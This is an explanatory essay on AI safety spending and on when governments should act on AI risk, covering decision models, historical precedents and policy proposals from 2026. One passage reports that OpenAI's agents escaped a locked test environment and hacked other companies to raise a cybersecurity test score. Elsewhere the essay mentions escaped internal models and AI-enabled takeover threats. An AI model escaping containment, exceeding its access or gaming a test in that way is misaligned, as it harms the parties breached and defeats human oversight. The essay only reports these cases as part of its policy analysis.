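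Governments spend less on AI safety specifically. *A genealogy of AI safety* records $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million from Canada, and about $20 million each from Australia and the US National Science Foundation. The total of about $310 million covers several years up to mid-2026, so annual spending is lower. The list includes only commitments that the compiler could find and itemise.

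The largest unknown is how much companies spend on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research computing, 6 percent is $600 million, more than all the listed donors gave in 2025. Companies together might therefore spend more on safety than charities and governments do, but outsiders can't check this without published accounts.

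The total also depends on what counts as safety spending. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Its stated goal is to build superintelligence and keep it safe. Including its funding would make every other item look small, but much of that money will presumably go towards making AI more capable.

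Spending has clearly grown fast. Ord put the 2020 worldwide total at between $10 million and $50 million, and Impatient_Longtermist cites an estimate of just over $100 million for 2024. These figures do not all cover the same things, so comparing them somewhat overstates the growth. The $1.8 billion that donors expected to give in 2026 is still less than 2 percent of the $100 billion a year that Jones considers easy to justify, and well under 1 percent of the recent increase in annual American investment in AI hardware.

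It is also more than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. When they wrote, the world spent less than $100 million a year on preventing an AI catastrophe, and they could argue that many of the best projects were unfunded. Donors may since have paid for some of those projects, so anyone who wants another billion dollars now has to show what it would add.

These figures all leave out most preparation for less extreme harms. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, for example, counts only research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks. Retraining, unemployment insurance, ordinary computer security, and the upkeep of schools and courts appear in other budgets, even when AI is one reason for the spending.

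## When to act, and whether ordinary policy is enough

Planning can be extraordinary in its scale, in the powers it requires or in how early it starts. A $10 billion programme to protect hospitals from cyberattacks would be large but require no new powers. A law letting officials block an AI model would greatly restrict companies, even though it would cost taxpayers little. If three diplomats drafted a treaty on machines that don't exist yet, only the early start would be extraordinary.

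Spending money, restricting people and starting early each need their own justification. High stakes, such as those in Charles Jones's model, can justify spending money, but they don't show that a government should restrict people or start today. The case for starting early depends on what would go wrong if people waited.

### When waiting pays

Suppose that preparing costs *C* and completely prevents a loss *L*, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. A government that never prepares loses *p* × *L* on average, so preparing is better than doing nothing when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If preparing costs $10 billion and the loss would be $100 billion, preparing is better when the probability is above 10 percent.

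But the government could also wait. Suppose a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real. The government would then pay the $10 billion only if the danger were real, at an average cost of 0.2 × $10 billion, or $2 billion.

Waiting is riskier if the answer might come too late. Let *q* be the chance that a real danger strikes before the government can respond. The average cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is then

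0.2 × [(1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × 100] = 2 + 18*q*

Waiting is better than preparing at once as long as *q* is below about 44 percent. Slow institutions raise *q*, because a law that takes three years to pass comes too late for a danger foreseen only two years ahead. Irreversible changes also raise it, because nobody can repair the damage afterwards.

A fourth option is to spend a little on preparing to respond quickly. Suppose $1 billion for monitoring, trained staff and draft laws would reduce *q* from 60 to 10 percent.

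| Average cost, in billions | Response always in time (*q* = 0) | Response usually too late (*q* = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | $20 | $20 |
| Prepare fully now | $10 | $10 |
| Wait | $2 | $12.8 |
| Spend $1 billion on speed, then wait | $3 | $4.8 |

If the response is likely to come too late, the small payment is much better than either full preparation or waiting. If the response would always be in time, the payment wastes only $1 billion. Andrew McAfee wanted roughly this when he refused to sign "We Must Act Now" and asked for the capability to respond quickly. Real decisions are harder because nobody knows *p* or *q*, and a year of research rarely settles anything.

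### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is hard to choose when to control a technology. While it is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Social media, one of Toby Walsh's examples of failed planning, fits this description well.

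Governments can ease both parts of the dilemma. They can learn about a technology's effects sooner by testing models and collecting reports of accidents. They can also keep the technology easier to change, for example by requiring hospitals to be able to run without their AI system for a week. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a similar problem mathematically. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but might turn out to have disastrous uses. If such uses emerge, some industries will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best plan is to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows.

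In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Half of the industries that switch cannot go back, and a disaster would cause yearly damage in each worth one to five times its output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring it to every industry. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the best plan takes almost 60 years.

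A better technology should spread more slowly, though this seems odd. This is because its damage grows with its abilities, and because a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. The model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year forever counts as about 71 times its first year's value. At 3.8 percent growth, it counts as 500 times. The model also doesn't work for growth above 4 percent, which many people who expect transformative AI predict. If the damage in an industry would be smaller than its output, the result reverses, and faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

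Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology. If people learn mainly from use, they learn less by waiting, and it would be better to try the technology in a few places first. The model is also about adoption, so it hardly applies to an AI agent that escapes from the laboratory that built it.

Nobody should therefore treat 40 years as a recommendation. The result about which uses to delay is more useful. Companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage, so a government can do better than leaving them alone if it bars the most dangerous uses until the risk looks low. Other uses remain allowed, and they provide some of the evidence about the risk.

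Early rules also have drawbacks. Gans (2024) warns that even the prospect of regulation could delay the adoption of AI, and cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after manufacturers faced a possible extension of their liability. Patent counts can't show whether the implants that went undeveloped would have helped or harmed patients, but a fall that large is a good reason to keep early rules narrow.

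### Preparations that cannot wait

William MacAskill, one of those who bet on explosive growth, and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue for starting early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimate that once AI does as much research as people do, its research effort will keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research grows by less than 5 percent. They expect this to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

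If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, but people would not have thought or negotiated ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

A sceptic might answer that AI can deal with these problems when they arise, because very capable AI can help write the treaties if it is safe, and the treaties won't matter if it isn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. Searching for new drugs by hand is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it far better, and most preparation for nanotechnology can wait. But they give several reasons why other work can't wait.

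Some dangers could arrive before AI that can deal with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a government, and would then control whatever more capable AI came later. This is their best argument, because it doesn't depend on predicting what the later AI could do.

Some opportunities also close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted almost 60 years, which is a reason both to take part in the talks and to be cautious, since a bad rule written in ignorance could last just as long.

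Other preparations are slow because they depend on people. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn a subject, and the people in office when AI becomes very powerful may have won their elections years earlier.

Finally, rivals may find it easier to agree to share power before they know who will win it. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. However, the winner would have no reason to keep the agreement, so it is worth little unless somebody can enforce it.

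The whole case is much weaker if no intelligence explosion is coming. If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right about slow adoption, governments have decades to write most of these rules and will write better ones later. Someone in 1925 could hardly have prepared specifically for nuclear weapons or the internet, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that nobody could have foreseen many of the last century's challenges.

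They therefore give priority to improving decisions in general, for example by giving civil servants access to the best AI. They also suggest agreeing in advance on an event that marks the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. It is hard to tell when that has happened. OpenAI's agents already complete almost half of the shorter research tasks they are given, but people still choose the tasks. The trigger is useful only if everyone also agrees on who will measure it and how.

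### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare without extraordinary powers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify stopping companies from selling some products. They accept that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because a criminal does not have to retrain a workforce before using AI.

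They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, if it burdens people who would not cause the harm themselves, or if it bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. Cost is not one of their criteria, so a very expensive programme could still be ordinary policy by their standard.

They object mainly to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly and has worked to some extent because bombs require enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material, its core methods are widely known, and rivals can catch up within months. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce might have to ban downloadable models, then restrict paid access, and eventually control where researchers may work. The United States once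 tried to limit encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to absorb harms and recover from them without having predicted each one. When malicious programs began spreading over the internet, companies improved browsers, paid people to report flaws and distributed fixes faster, without governments restricting access to computers. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could likewise screen orders more carefully, which would make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker had used AI.

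This argument is strong for attacks that a society can recover from, but much weaker for extinction or a permanent loss of control. Resilience can also be too slow. Repairs already lag far behind the software flaws that AI finds, so even a few months' delay before attackers get a new model could help. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this and think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

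Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments neglect resilience. It requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. They see this as a reason to improve ordinary government, but it is also a reason to doubt that resilience will be ready in time.

Slowing AI down and becoming more resilient can support each other. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman later said that developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

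### Recombinant DNA and the year 2000

The biologists who met in 1975 to discuss combining DNA from different organisms acted unusually early, before anyone had come to harm. They matched the strictness of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment. American officials began relaxing the resulting rules in the late 1970s, as evidence grew that most of the work was safe. No known epidemic followed, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

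Preparation for the year 2000 was extraordinary in scale. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Common estimates of the worldwide repair cost range from $300 billion to $600 billion. Governments needed few new powers, because companies had good reasons to fix their own systems. Very little went wrong on January 1, and many people decided the danger had been a myth.

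The Y2K bug was a real problem in at least some places. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the year changed to 2000, and more than 150 of them received the wrong result from a test for Down's syndrome.

Successful preparation can look unnecessary because a disaster that people prevent and a disaster that was never coming leave the same evidence. Suppose people think a danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, and their preparation would stop nine out of ten real disasters. There is then a 95 percent chance that no disaster happens. If none does, the chance that the danger was real falls only from 50 to 47 percent. The absence of a disaster is therefore almost no evidence that the money spent on preparation was wasted, though it doesn't suggest the money was well spent.

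Comparing countries that prepared with countries that didn't is more informative. Italy and South Korea are often said to have done much less about the year 2000 computer bug than the United States, and they had hardly any more trouble. That suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, especially on systems that could have been repaired the day after they failed. But those countries also used software that companies elsewhere had already corrected, so the comparison understates the value of the repairs.

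Both problems were easier than AI. Programmers in 1999 knew the deadline, the fault and the repair, and nobody profited from leaving the fault alone. The biologists were a small group who relied mostly on public money. An AI company that pauses may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and nobody knows when the danger would come or has a tested remedy for losing control of a very capable system. The biologists' rules are still a useful model in one respect, because officials could loosen them as they learned more.

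### The proposals of 2026

Governments, companies and their employees made many proposals in 2026. The main ones range from building tools for later use to a permanent ban.

| Proposal | What it would do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Develop ways to slow AI down if necessary | No limits yet |
| US executive order (June) | Let the government review top models for up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |
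| Manchester Compact (November) | Commit countries to human control, openness about risks and independent checks | International agreement, not yet written |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Require safety plans, reports and independent audits | Law, if Congress passes it |
| Amodei's plan (November) | Add a waiting period and let the government block models | Law, if Congress passes it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until there are federal rules | Law, if Congress passes it |

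More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the statement asks for preparation and would not change the pace now. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that no company or country wants to slow down alone, so each would need a way to verify that the others had slowed down too. The request closely resembles the $1 billion option in the worked example. Its weakness is that it specifies no tools, budget or trigger.

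Under the executive order, developers can decline the 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. LawAI, which studies AI law, objects to officials using powers that weren't designed for AI without giving the company due process. It wants legislation instead. The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's fear that governments will bypass normal procedures, and it shows that adopting a mild policy doesn't prevent a government from imposing a much stronger one.

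Congress can sometimes introduce a bill quickly, but passing one is harder. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after publishing a longer draft, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts. The draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and accept outside audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *AI leaders beg* that there were still no new federal AI laws at the start of December.

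Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency rules, because its CEO, Dario Amodei, thought the risks were too unclear for anything more precise. He changed his mind after the company's Mythos Preview model proved very good at finding security flaws, and in June he called for mandatory testing, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He went further on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before training, outside evaluators inside each company, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor.

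Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks this wait is too short. Its effect depends on how fast AI is improving. If companies need nine months to build each new generation, adding three months slows them by a quarter. If AI eventually builds each generation in one month, the same wait cuts the pace from twelve generations a year to three. The wait would therefore slow progress most when progress was most dangerous, though three generations a year could still be more than regulators could follow.

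David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the fixed costs and small ones can't. Anthropic's June framework would have exempted small developers, which addresses much of this objection. But it would also have left out small models that anyone can download and modify, some of which could be dangerous.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might continue dangerously with government approval. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes most of the plan but doubts that risk reports will constrain a company that wants to reveal little. He adds that the laboratories have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised.

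Charlie Bullock of LawAI supports many of the proposals but distrusts Anthropic, because the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have limited the government's power to block models. That lobbying is a good reason to watch what the company does next, but it is weak evidence about whether the plan would work.

**The proposed ban.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down is not enough. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A ban would be the right policy if very capable AI were almost certain to escape control. If that were less likely, a ban would give up large benefits. It would also still need the verification methods that "Pacing the Frontier" calls for, because an American ban would not bind China.

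Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign the Manchester Compact at a summit on November 27–28, 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the compact would commit them to making AI benefit the public. Burnham relied on advice from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes AI could outpace human control but remains "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he has admitted the world cannot wait for the summit before acting.

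The larger obstacle is the United States. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Without American support, the compact would have little power over most of the leading companies.

### Measures that suit fast and slow change

Some preparation is worthwhile whether AI transforms society in five years or fifty. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to respond to many different futures, because nobody knows what transformative AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. The paper assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, but much of that capacity would be useful even if this didn't happen.

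| Measure | If change is slow | If change is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports and independent testing | Better evidence for future rules | Earlier warning |
| Faster software repairs in hospitals and utilities | Fewer ordinary cyberattacks succeed | Less damage from AI-assisted attacks |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Protection against any deliberate outbreak | Protection when more people have the knowledge |
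| Technical experts in government | Better purchasing and regulation | Officials can judge a new danger in days |
| Unemployment support that expands automatically | Costs little while few people need it | Reaches people without a new law |
| Ways to verify a joint slowdown | Mostly unused | Makes a slowdown possible |

Unlike the others, the last measure pays off mainly if change is fast, so it is worth adopting only if it continues to cost little. Unemployment support is easier to defend, since most economists in Karger and colleagues' survey favoured more generous insurance for displaced workers while expecting ordinary growth.

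Many of these measures cost little compared with the sums Jones discusses. The American government's AI testing centre receives about $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. Matching the British budget would cost about $70 million more a year, or roughly 20 cents per American.

People who expect dramatic change can still favour modest policy. The policy analyst Dean Ball believes AGI will change the nature of government, but in an interview with Wiblin he argued for cheap, targeted improvements. He accepts that some determined criminals will get past the first safeguards and relies on later defences to stop them.

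That approach works less well for a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it fails. Governments might then need the power to stop a company before it trains or releases a model, and they are unlikely to write a good law during an emergency. Congress could pass the law in advance, let officials use the power only when a model fails a published test, and have the law expire after a few years unless renewed. Companies could appeal to a court, and the June withdrawal suggests they will need to.

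Such a law would still restrict companies before they had harmed anyone, so it would be extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, but it would not bypass the legislature. It would also depend on tests that can detect the danger. If Westover and Sheffield are right that no such tests exist, developing them is more urgent than deciding the penalty for failing them.
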